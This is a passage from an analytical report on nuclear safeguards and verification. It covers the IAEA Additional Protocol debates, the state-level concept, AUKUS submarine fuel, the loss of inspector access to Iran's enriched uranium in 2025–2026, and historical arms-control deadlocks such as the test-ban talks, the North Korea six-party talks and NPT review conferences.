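Rockwood argues that the agency needed a protocol even though it already had this right, because a right is of limited use without the practical means to exercise it. The special inspections available under a comprehensive agreement are slow and confrontational, while the protocol provides routine access that nobody has to treat as an accusation.

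A subtler objection is that the agency is allowed to follow up signs of secret work but not to look for them. She dismisses this because inspectors who don't look will seldom find anything. Blix made the same point in 1995 with the old joke about the man who searches for his key under the street lamp because the light is better there.

Rockwood is right about the text. The narrow reading would also, absurdly, let a state put material beyond the inspectors' reach by failing to declare it. She is less fair in calling her opponents disingenuous. The agency's own specialists took the narrow view in 1981, and Rockwood calls it the conventional belief of the time, though an ill-founded one. A government that signed in the 1970s could honestly have understood its obligations that way. But the Board had settled the question by 1993, and governments that took part in those decisions can hardly claim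 twenty years later that they never agreed.

### The quarrel over the state-level concept

The argument over completeness came back in 2012 as part of a dispute about how the agency plans its inspections.

Under the old system, two similar reactors got the same inspections wherever they were. Under the state-level concept, inspections depend on the country as a whole. Analysts list the ways a state could get material for a bomb and the steps each would take. For example, a state with power reactors but no reprocessing plant would have to remove spent fuel and build a secret plant to extract the plutonium, so inspectors would watch the fuel ponds and look for signs of such a plant, such as purchases of remote-handling equipment. In a state with a large enrichment plant, inspectors would spend more time there.

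The agency had been moving this way since the 1990s, first in states that had the broader conclusion. In 2010 it said it would extend the approach to all states. Russia attacked the plan in 2012, and other governments shared some of its concerns. Rockwood found Russia's opposition surprising, since Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, had no comprehensive agreement of its own.

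The critics feared that the agency would make political judgements about states and call them technical. They wanted to know what counted as "safeguards-relevant information", and why the staff could introduce the concept without the Board's approval. According to the Belfer Center, Russia and others also worried about forged evidence, much as Australia had in 1970.

These objections had more merit than their timing suggests. If two countries have the same plants, the one that gets more inspections will want to know why, and the answer may rest on intelligence from its enemies. Forgery was a real problem too. In 2003 the IAEA found that some documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were fake.

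That episode also supports the defence, because the agency checked the documents and rejected them. The Belfer Center similarly argues that information only tells inspectors where to look, and if it names a place, they can test it by going there. An innocent state has every reason to let them. This argument is reassuring when the tip is about a building, but much less so when it is about what a scientist said ten years ago.

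Rockwood's main reply was that the critics were endangering something more important than the concept, the agency's right to check completeness. If governments used the quarrel to take back that right, she warned, safeguards would return to what they had been before 1991. She said the concept was only a name for evaluating a state as a whole, which the agency had done for years. She granted that the agency had explained itself poorly and that states had real questions.

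The General Conference, where all IAEA members sit, asked for a report on the concept in 2012. The Board took note of the report in September 2013, which implies neither approval nor disapproval. A longer document followed in August 2014, with assurances that the concept gave the agency no new rights and that decisions would rest on technical grounds. The Board took note of that too, and the agency continued to use the concept. The critics got more explanation and a promise of consultation, but the agency kept its right to check whether states' declarations were complete.

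### The states outside the protocol

Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, 44 had no Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2025. Four other states (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan) had no safeguards agreement at all at the end of 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Most of these countries have little or no nuclear material.

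Argentina, Brazil and Egypt do have nuclear programmes, and they have long refused to accept more inspection. Brazil objects to taking on new duties while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. It also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its submarine programme, and points out that it and Argentina already inspect each other. Egypt will not accept more inspection while Israel stays outside the NPT. Non-nuclear-weapon states made the same complaint about disarmament in the 1960s, and the Belfer Center reports that dissatisfaction over it has been growing.

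Since the protocol is voluntary, a government planning a secret programme can decline it and point to Brazil as a respectable state that has done the same. Larrimore suggested in 2003 that exporters should sell nuclear equipment only to states with a protocol. In 2011 the main exporting countries adopted this condition only for enrichment and reprocessing technology, and they accepted a regional system like the one between Argentina and Brazil as a temporary substitute.

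### Money and staff

Governments asked the agency to look for secret sites but gave it little extra money. Its budget hardly grew in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, and Rockwood describes the safeguards budget as static again after that. The Belfer Center, writing before the present crisis over Iran, calculated that the agency's spending on safeguards was a little over 3 per cent of what New York City spent on its police.

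The agreements require routine inspections, so those come first, and the search for undeclared sites gets the resources that are left. In 2026 the agency also took on the excavations in Syria and the monitoring of 73 tonnes of uranium. Cutting visits to trusted states frees some inspectors, which is one reason the state-level concept matters so much to the agency.

More money would help the agency analyse samples faster and buy more images, but it would not have led inspectors to the Libyan centrifuges. To find those, the agency would have needed intelligence that only a few governments have, and those governments decide what to share. Israel chose to bomb the Syrian reactor without telling the agency about it. The Belfer Center attributes this choice partly to the Board's years of avoiding a decision on Iran.

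### Submarine fuel

The reforms left one gap unchanged. A clause written by the committee of 1970–71 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards to fuel a submarine reactor. The state must tell the agency how much it is withdrawing and put the material back under safeguards once it returns to peaceful use. The agency must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing and reporting. It has no say over the military activity and no right to secret information about it.

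For fifty years this hardly mattered because no state used the clause. In September 2021, Australia announced under the AUKUS partnership that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. The first are due in the early 2030s. Their reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and outside analysts estimate that each boat's fuel weighs several hundred kilograms. Even 250 kg of U-235 would be ten significant quantities, and inspectors would have no access to it for about thirty years.

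China objects that nuclear-weapon states would be giving weapons-grade material to a state that has renounced nuclear weapons, and argues that all the agency's members should decide on the terms. Australia replies that the NPT has never banned naval reactors and that the terms are for Australia and the agency to settle, with the agency reporting to the Board. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. The reactors will arrive welded shut, and removing the fuel would wreck the submarine and require a plant that Australia doesn't have.

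Few people outside China seriously suspect Australia, which has an Additional Protocol and has long had the broader conclusion. The countries that may follow it are more worrying. Brazil has been discussing its own arrangement with the agency, and in late 2025 the United States backed South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. Brazil will enrich its own uranium and make its own fuel, so somebody has to decide where the military use begins. If it begins when the fuel is loaded into the submarine, inspectors lose sight of finished fuel they have already counted. If it begins earlier, at the enrichment plant or the fuel factory, they lose sight of loose material where it is easiest to divert.

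## What does the loss of access in Iran show?

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1974. Since 2002 its case has tested almost every part of the system, from the search for undeclared sites to the Board's power to refer a state to the Security Council. Since June 2025 it has also raised, on a larger scale than any earlier case, the question of what happens to material that inspectors have already measured when a war drives them out.

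### From Natanz to the nuclear deal

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors need. Building the Natanz plant did not in itself break Iran's agreement, because the old 180-day rule still applied in Iran and did not yet require it to declare the plant. But inspectors who followed up in 2003 found violations. Iran had imported uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, tested centrifuges with some of it, and separated a little plutonium. Inspectors' swabs also picked up highly enriched uranium. Iran said this came in on second-hand centrifuge parts from the Khan network, and the agency's later work largely supported that explanation.

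The Board took three years to rule. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had suspended enrichment and was applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, and many governments did not want to upset the talks. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, after the talks went badly, and referred the case to the Security Council the following February. Iran then stopped applying the protocol. The Council passed six resolutions by 2010, most of which imposed sanctions, but Iran went on enriching. In 2009 Western governments exposed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

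In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Iran accepted limits on enrichment, including a ceiling of 3.67 per cent, in return for sanctions relief. It also accepted much more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, and the deal let inspectors follow both from the point where Iran produced them.

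| Monitoring under the deal | What it could show | After February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and counts at centrifuge workshops | How many centrifuges Iran made and where they went | The agency lost access to the workshops |
| Monitoring of uranium concentrate | Whether Iran sent uranium to an undeclared plant | Iran ended it |
| Additional Protocol, applied provisionally | Activities beyond the declared plants | Iran stopped updating its declarations and admitting inspectors under the protocol |
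| Modified Code 3.1 | New plants, as soon as Iran decided to build them | Iran stopped applying it, though the agency considers it binding |
| Daily access and continuous measurement at Natanz | Whether Iran kept to the enrichment limits | Inspectors kept visiting under the ordinary agreement |

The deal's monitoring and the protocol were not very expensive. The IAEA (2025) put their combined cost at €10.4 million a year.

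The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the agency had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped allowing the extra monitoring, and two months later it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

From then on the agency could measure Iran's enriched uranium but could not say how many centrifuges Iran had. Iran also withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. Even so, inspectors were at Iranian sites almost every day until June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024) could easily have given the impression that inspectors had been shut out since 2021.

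### Two separate disputes

The Board's finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025 concerned traces of uranium, not missing enriched uranium. Inspectors had found the traces from 2019 onwards at places Iran had never declared, and Iran did not explain them to the agency's satisfaction. In May 2025 the agency linked several of these places to a secret nuclear programme that had run until the early 2000s, but it reported no credible sign that such a programme was still going on.

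Iran had declared its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and inspectors had been measuring it regularly. It became a problem only when they lost access. The two disputes now appear in the same resolutions, so press reports often merge them. Some reports also bring in Iran's past weapons research, a still older question, although the Board closed that inquiry in December 2015. Grossi, the director general, wrote to Iran in October 2026 to distinguish these matters. According to a condensed Persian text of the agency's November report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, he said that the recent resolutions dealt with undeclared material identified since 2020, not with the questions covered in 2015.

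### The inspectors leave and partly return

On the day of the Board's finding, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. As Asharq Al-Awsat reported in November 2026, the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. If Iran had still been applying modified Code 3.1, inspectors would probably have known its location long before the war.

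Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month for safety reasons. Iran had not expelled them, but on 2 July its president signed a law suspending cooperation, and their return then depended on Iran.

Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspectors could return. The agreement set out procedures for all of Iran's declared facilities, and Iran promised a report on the bombed ones and the material in them. Some inspections resumed. *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, from the Iranian news agency IMNA, quotes Grossi as saying that inspectors had access to almost all the undamaged facilities. But they did not get into the bombed enrichment plants or see the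 enriched uranium. Grossi told the Board on 19 November that the status of the uranium "needs urgently to be addressed".

The next day the Board asked him to report on the stockpile every quarter, including its locations, quantities and chemical form. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Iran gave up little by doing this, because the agency had already reported that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

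The IAEA's June 2026 report recounts the smaller requests that the agency made by letter early that year. On 6 February it told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, and asked to check the material. It also asked to examine the design of the new enrichment plant, and offered to do so in an office in Tehran instead of at the site. Iran replied that the tunnels and the plant had both come under illegal attack. It had already written that the threats against it made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

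Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its remaining inspections.

### The second war and the referral

During March and April, the agency could follow the war's effects on nuclear sites only through satellite images and messages from Iran. It saw damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. Something had also struck a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station. Inspectors returned on 1 June for a three-day visit to Bushehr, the only Iranian nuclear site they could enter.

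A political settlement seemed possible that month. On 17 June, Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement. One option was to dilute it in Iran under the agency's supervision. A week later, Grossi said inspections would go ahead, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. But Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and Iran said it would take measures of its own in response. According to Tabnak, the agency repeatedly gave notice of inspections at a research reactor in Tehran and a nearby laboratory but did not get in.

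On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure.

Russia, China and Iran also denied that the agency had a legal basis for some of its reporting. Their objection goes back to September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the nuclear deal to bring back the old Security Council resolutions. Iran and its allies consider that step invalid and say the resolutions expired the following month. Their argument does not affect Iran's safeguards agreement, which binds it regardless of any Council resolution.

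In its report of 13 November, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the passage, along with Grossi's suggestion of "technical and gradual measures" to let inspectors return. He had told the Security Council in October that a revised Cairo agreement could help. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand to inspect the attacked sites while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*.

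### How much uranium is out of sight?

The agency's last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, for 13 June 2025, is based on Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and the plants' operating records. Most of the uranium was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. The last two columns below are upper limits because the agency gives each group's enrichment only as "up to" a certain level.

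| Enrichment | Uranium | U-235 at most | Significant quantities at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 0.5, or 1.5 if it counts as highly enriched |
| up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

The last row matters most:

440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of U-235, and 264.5 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.

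Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this stock, or 98 per cent. The agency had estimated the other 8 kg, which would contain at most a fifth of a significant quantity. So before the war there was very little doubt about how much Iran had.

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235. Enrichment to 60 per cent cuts that to two-thirds of an atom, and enrichment to the 90 per cent typical of weapons cuts it to about a ninth. At 60 per cent, centrifuges have therefore removed more than 99 per cent of the U-238 that must be removed to reach 90 per cent. A small hidden plant could do the rest, and the agency has not been able to count Iran's new centrifuges since 2021.

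None of this means that Iran has made a bomb or moved the uranium. Grossi said in March 2026 that the agency believed much of it was still in the Isfahan tunnels, and in October he said there was no sign of Iran repairing the bombed sites. But satellite images can't confirm that the uranium is still there. As a solid, the whole 60 per cent stock would take up only about 130 litres, although Iran would have to keep it in many small containers to prevent a chain reaction. An analyst who sees a lorry at a tunnel entrance can't tell whether it is carrying any of them.

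Inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the stock to rule out the loss of enough for one bomb, because one significant quantity is about 42 kg of this material. The Straits Times reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg is at one site. If inspectors found exactly 200 kg there, the remaining 241 kg would amount to 5.8 significant quantities.

If the containers are intact, the inspectors' old records would help, because they can compare the containers' number and weight with earlier measurements. If some burst in the bombing, Iran might truly be unable to say where all the uranium went. Inspectors would then face the kind of discrepancy that took years to resolve at Tokai, but with a state much less cooperative than Japan. By the November report, the agency had gone seventeen months without a measurement, against its goal of one month.

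### Is Iran hiding something or protecting itself?

Western governments regard Iran's refusal as obstruction. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that there was "no technical reason" why inspectors could not visit the damaged sites, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* by the Iranian news agency ABNA24. Grossi has said throughout that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

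Iran answers that the attacks created the problem. According to ABNA24, Iran's main fear is that the United States will see what inspectors learn and use it to choose targets. Iran also points out that Israel attacked in June 2025, one day after the Board's finding, and that the 2026 war began one day after the agency reported activity near the bombed sites, as Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes.

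The timing is weak evidence that the agency's reports caused the attacks. Governments plan such operations for months, and the finding of June 2025 was about old sites that nobody needed to bomb. Iran has much better reason to fear giving away locations. The Board, which includes the United States and its allies, has asked for reports that include the locations of the uranium. In September 2026, Trump said of a fortified mountain near Natanz, "We may hit Pickaxe very soon." An Iranian official who let inspectors confirm that the uranium was in a particular tunnel could reasonably expect the United States to bomb it. A new American offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work added to this fear. Iran said the offer might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi could only reply that the agency would try to protect confidential information.

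But this fear does not explain everything Iran has refused. The agency's June report lists thirteen facilities that the 2025 attacks did not damage. Three are units at Bushehr, and inspectors could not visit the other ten, although their locations are already known. Iran also refused to discuss the design of the Isfahan plant in a Tehran office. That discussion could have revealed something about the site, but Iran did not offer a more limited one. Iran admits inspectors to Bushehr, even though a strike came close to the reactor. It has good reasons to keep the location of its 60 per cent uranium secret, but it is also using access in general to bargain. Grossi told the Board in September that Iran would not cooperate "until there is some agreement in the wider political negotiation".

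The legal argument favours the agency, because Iran's agreement has no clause that suspends inspections during a war. Iran could give notice and leave the NPT, but it has stayed in, so its duties continue. Iran's complaint about the attackers is stronger. The agency's members have resolved that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter, and Grossi has repeated that such facilities must never be attacked. Yet the Board has passed several resolutions demanding access without imposing any duty on the attackers. Iran's demand for a formal condemnation is partly a tactic, but it also reflects this imbalance.

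### Which kind of adequacy failed?

Inspectors did well at the declared plants. They measured almost all of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and the agency reported the amount to governments every quarter. Nothing in the published record suggests that Iran diverted any of it while inspectors were there. The figure of 440.9 kg for the missing uranium comes from their work, which counts against citing it as a failure of detection.

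Inspectors have a poorer record of finding undeclared sites. An opposition group exposed Natanz, and Western intelligence found Fordow. Inspectors were good at following up such leads, and their samples later revealed uranium at sites that Iran had tried to clean. But without the protocol and modified Code 3.1, they learned about the Isfahan plant only when Iran chose to disclose it.

IAEA inspectors have had almost no access in Iran since June 2025. Cameras and seals could not have prevented this, because a state can always refuse to let inspectors in. But the loss of access would have done less damage if the monitoring in place in 2016 had continued until the bombing started. The agency would then have known roughly how many centrifuges Iran had made, and so how much equipment a secret plant could contain. It lost this knowledge because the United States left a deal that Iran was keeping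 and Iran retaliated by restricting monitoring.

Governments responded badly. They took six years to find Iran in non-compliance and fifteen more months to refer it to the UN Security Council. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that governments have also never agreed on what counts as non-compliance or what should follow from it. This lets the Board treat each case on its merits, but an inspected state can't predict the consequences of a finding. After June 2025, some states may fear that a finding will lead to an air raid. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China were expected to use their vetoes.

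Israel and the United States could reply that waiting for proof of diversion would have been reckless. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment, so Iran could legally build up uranium close to weapons grade as long as inspectors could count it. It might then have needed only weeks to turn that uranium into a weapon. This is a serious objection to relying on timely detection, and it resembles Cochran's argument that such material leaves no time to respond. The bombing wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, but nobody has shown that it destroyed the uranium, and it ended the inspections through which governments would have learned if Iran had started to move it.

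## Do verification disputes cause more deadlocks than other issues?

No published count seems to support the common claim that verification causes more deadlocks in arms control than any other issue. Such a count would require a list of failed negotiations and the reason each one failed. The nearest thing to that list, a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, contains only agreements that states concluded. Disagreement over inspection kept the 1963 test-ban treaty from covering underground explosions and stalled the six-party talks with North Korea in 2008. But other negotiations broke down over who would disarm first, over a war, or over whether to negotiate at all.

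A deadlock counts as caused by verification only if governments broadly agree on what to limit but not on how to check it, and resolving that disagreement would have been enough to produce a deal. Disputes over whether a state has broken an existing rule are about compliance, and disputes over how to punish it are about enforcement, although people often call these verification disputes too.

It is harder to judge whether a government's objection to verification is sincere, because a government that doesn't want a treaty can call it unverifiable instead of saying so. One clue is what happened after one side gave way on inspection. Verification was probably the real obstacle if the talks then succeeded, but probably not if the other side found a new objection.

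### Three inspections or seven?

In 1958, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Governments could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The West therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were enough, according to an official American history in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025).

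The two sides spent years bargaining over the number of visits:

| | Western request, visits a year | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Time's *Test Ban Chronology* attributes the Soviet withdrawal of 1961 to Moscow's charge that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the December 1962 offer in a letter, believing that an American negotiator had already told the Soviets a few visits would be enough. President Kennedy replied that the only figure the negotiator had mentioned was eight to ten.

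Suppose that 50 tremors a year remain unexplained, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, seven visits 14 per cent and twenty visits 40 per cent. If five of the tremors were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 28, 55 and 93 per cent. Real inspectors would do better, since they would pick the most suspicious sites. The difference between three and seven visits still mattered, because it could roughly double a cheat's risk of being caught.

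But no calculation showed that seven visits were enough and three were not. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the US Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In spring 1963 the British and American leaders told Khrushchev that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (US Department of State, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*).

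The two sides never resolved that dispute. *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that they also disagreed about how inspectors would work, where to put seismic stations, and whether the Soviet Union could veto the control body's operations. All of these were questions about verification. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow left out underground tests and agreed within two weeks to ban the rest. This is good evidence that verification was the obstacle, because the deadlock ended as soon as they removed the part that needed inspectors.

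Relations between the two countries mattered too. Drawing on his years as a Soviet and Russian negotiator, Sokov (2025) argues in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments want an agreement. That explains why they reached one in 1963, but not why it left out underground tests.

The later history of the test ban supports the claim less. When the three governments tried again in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union accepted inspections in principle, along with seismic stations on its territory, but they still got no treaty. American weapons laboratories and military chiefs opposed a permanent ban, and relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1996, when negotiators in Geneva had a draft of a complete ban with a worldwide monitoring system, India blocked it. India wanted the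 nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and it objected to a clause that required India to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it, but the treaty has not entered into force.

### North Korea and the right to take samples

The six-party talks brought together North Korea, South Korea, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. In June 2008 North Korea handed over a declaration of its plutonium programme, and it blew up a cooling tower at Yongbyon the next day. The United States was due to remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, but first wanted a plan for checking the declaration.

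In October 2008 the United States said it had an understanding that inspectors could take samples, and could visit undeclared sites if both sides agreed. It then took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. A month later, North Korea said it had agreed only to visits to Yongbyon, a review of documents and interviews with technicians. The six governments in the talks met in Beijing in December to put the verification plan in writing but failed, mainly because North Korea would not let samples leave the country. Sampling had exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992.

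The talks faced other obstacles. The declaration did not settle American questions about uranium enrichment or about North Korea's help to Syria. Japan refused to contribute fuel aid until North Korea accounted for Japanese citizens it had abducted. George W. Bush's presidency was about to end, and Kim Jong Il, the North Korean leader, had reportedly suffered a stroke. North Korea left the talks in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch.

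Even so, this is the clearest case of a deadlock over verification, because the parties had a text on almost everything else and could not agree on one method of inspection, sampling. A compromise on sampling may still not have led to disarmament. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern enrichment plant at Yongbyon. If it was already working on enrichment in 2008, it had good reason to refuse samples, and the underlying dispute was over whether it would give up its weapons programme.

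### Verification among other obstacles

People often cite the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, first. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a UN commission that debated where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. But the plan did not say how inspection would work, and the American and Soviet governments were further apart on other matters than on inspection.

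Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after an international authority had taken over all dangerous nuclear work, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto in the Security Council. The commission approved the American approach at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspection of declared plants, far less than the Americans wanted. Even if the two sides had agreed on access, the Soviet Union would still have had to halt its bomb project while the United States kept a stockpile.

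The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. By 2001 the chairman had a complete draft under which states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, receive occasional visits, and face an investigation if another member accused them of a violation. In July the United States rejected the draft and the approach behind it, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets.

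Daley also lists a trade dispute over export controls among the causes of the failure. Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western suppliers' restrictions on biological equipment, and the suppliers refused. Verification was still the main subject of the talks, but that was almost inevitable because the protocol's purpose was to provide it. The American objections were also hard to satisfy together, because stronger inspections would have answered the first and strengthened the second. In December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, which suggests that it opposed a protocol of this kind and not just particular clauses.

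The proposed treaty to stop producing fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons is a better test, because the United States changed its position on verification twice. In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for an "effectively verifiable" treaty. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, agreed on a mandate in 1995. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 without producing a text, but the conference held no other negotiations on the treaty. For several years China would not let talks start unless the conference also discussed weapons in space.

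In 2004 the United States announced that nobody could effectively verify a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, and two years later it proposed one without international verification. In 2009 it went back to supporting verification. The Conference on Disarmament then adopted a programme of work that included the treaty, but Pakistan prevented the conference from carrying it out. Pakistan argues that a ban covering only future production would leave India with a permanent advantage in existing stocks. The dispute had therefore moved from verification to what the treaty should cover. Anyone counting deadlocks by cause would have to decide whether to count this as one failure or a new one every year.

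### Talks that broke on other matters

In early 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to delay ratifying the SALT II treaty, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In November 1983 the Soviet Union walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles because new American missiles were arriving in West Germany. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on huge reductions in nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over whether the United States could test missile defences outside the laboratory. More recently, according to Sokov, the United States refused in 2022 to resume arms control working groups because of the Russian attack on Ukraine, and when it changed its mind a year later, Russia refused.

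Negotiations on conventional forces in Europe are harder to classify. From 1973 until the late 1980s, NATO and the Warsaw Pact argued partly about how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had in Central Europe, where the West counted far more than the East admitted. One could call this a verification dispute because it concerned declared numbers, but the alliances also disagreed about how deeply each should cut. Neither side won the argument about the figures. Sokov credits the breakthrough to a new negotiating mandate, which led to a treaty in 1990.

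### What stopped the NPT review conferences?

The NPT's members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty and normally try to adopt a final declaration by consensus. Seven of the eleven conferences up to 2026 ended without one. Official documents don't always explain why. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces the official conclusion of the 2022 conference, which reports only that members could not agree "despite intensive consultations". Information about the causes comes from closing statements and observers' accounts.

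| Conference without a final declaration | Main obstacle | Part played by safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Disarmament | Almost complete agreement on the wording |
| 1990 | Test ban, and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states without them | Not the obstacle |
| 1995 | Disagreements over the review, while members concentrated on extending the treaty | Long debate over Iraq and North Korea |
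| 2005 | The agenda, and the disarmament commitments of 2000 | Little time left to negotiate |
| 2015 | A conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | Not the obstacle |
| 2022 | Ukraine's occupied nuclear power station | Dispute over submarine fuel, settled in the draft |
| 2026 | Iran | Central, over compliance |

Stoiber (2003), in *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000*, is the main source for the first three. He quotes the president of the 1980 conference, who reported "almost complete unanimity" on safeguards and called progress on disarmament disappointing. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* counts 1995 as a success with a final declaration, but Stoiber explains more precisely that the members adopted a package of decisions, including the treaty's indefinite extension, without a declaration reviewing how the treaty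 had worked. In 2005, according to Disarmament Diplomacy, Egypt blocked the draft agenda because it left out the outcome of the previous conference, whose disarmament commitments Egypt wanted to protect.

The 2015 NPT Review Conference shows that the issue that ends a meeting isn't always the one that dominated it. *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2015) reports that disarmament took up most of the four weeks. *Consensus Eludes Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference as Positions Harden* (United Nations, 2015) records widespread unhappiness about disarmament. Austria, for example, thought the draft fell far short. But many of the dissatisfied states would have accepted the text, and Britain called the Middle East the "sole stumbling block", according to SIPRI (2016). The draft would have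 had the UN secretary-general convene a conference on a Middle East zone by March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft, and Canada complained that it would impose an outcome on Israel, which has never joined the NPT.

In 2022 only Russia objected to the final draft. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine* reports that Russia wanted changes to passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which its forces had occupied, including one on "ensuring control by Ukraine's competent" authorities. The dispute was about the war and who controlled the plant. It involved safeguards only indirectly, in that 55 states and the European Union complained that the occupation had undermined them. Wan's *The 10th review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* shows that members did settle a safeguards dispute that year. China wanted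 a special committee to discuss Australia's planned nuclear submarines, but negotiators reduced the matter to three mild sentences urging states seeking naval reactors to deal openly with the IAEA.

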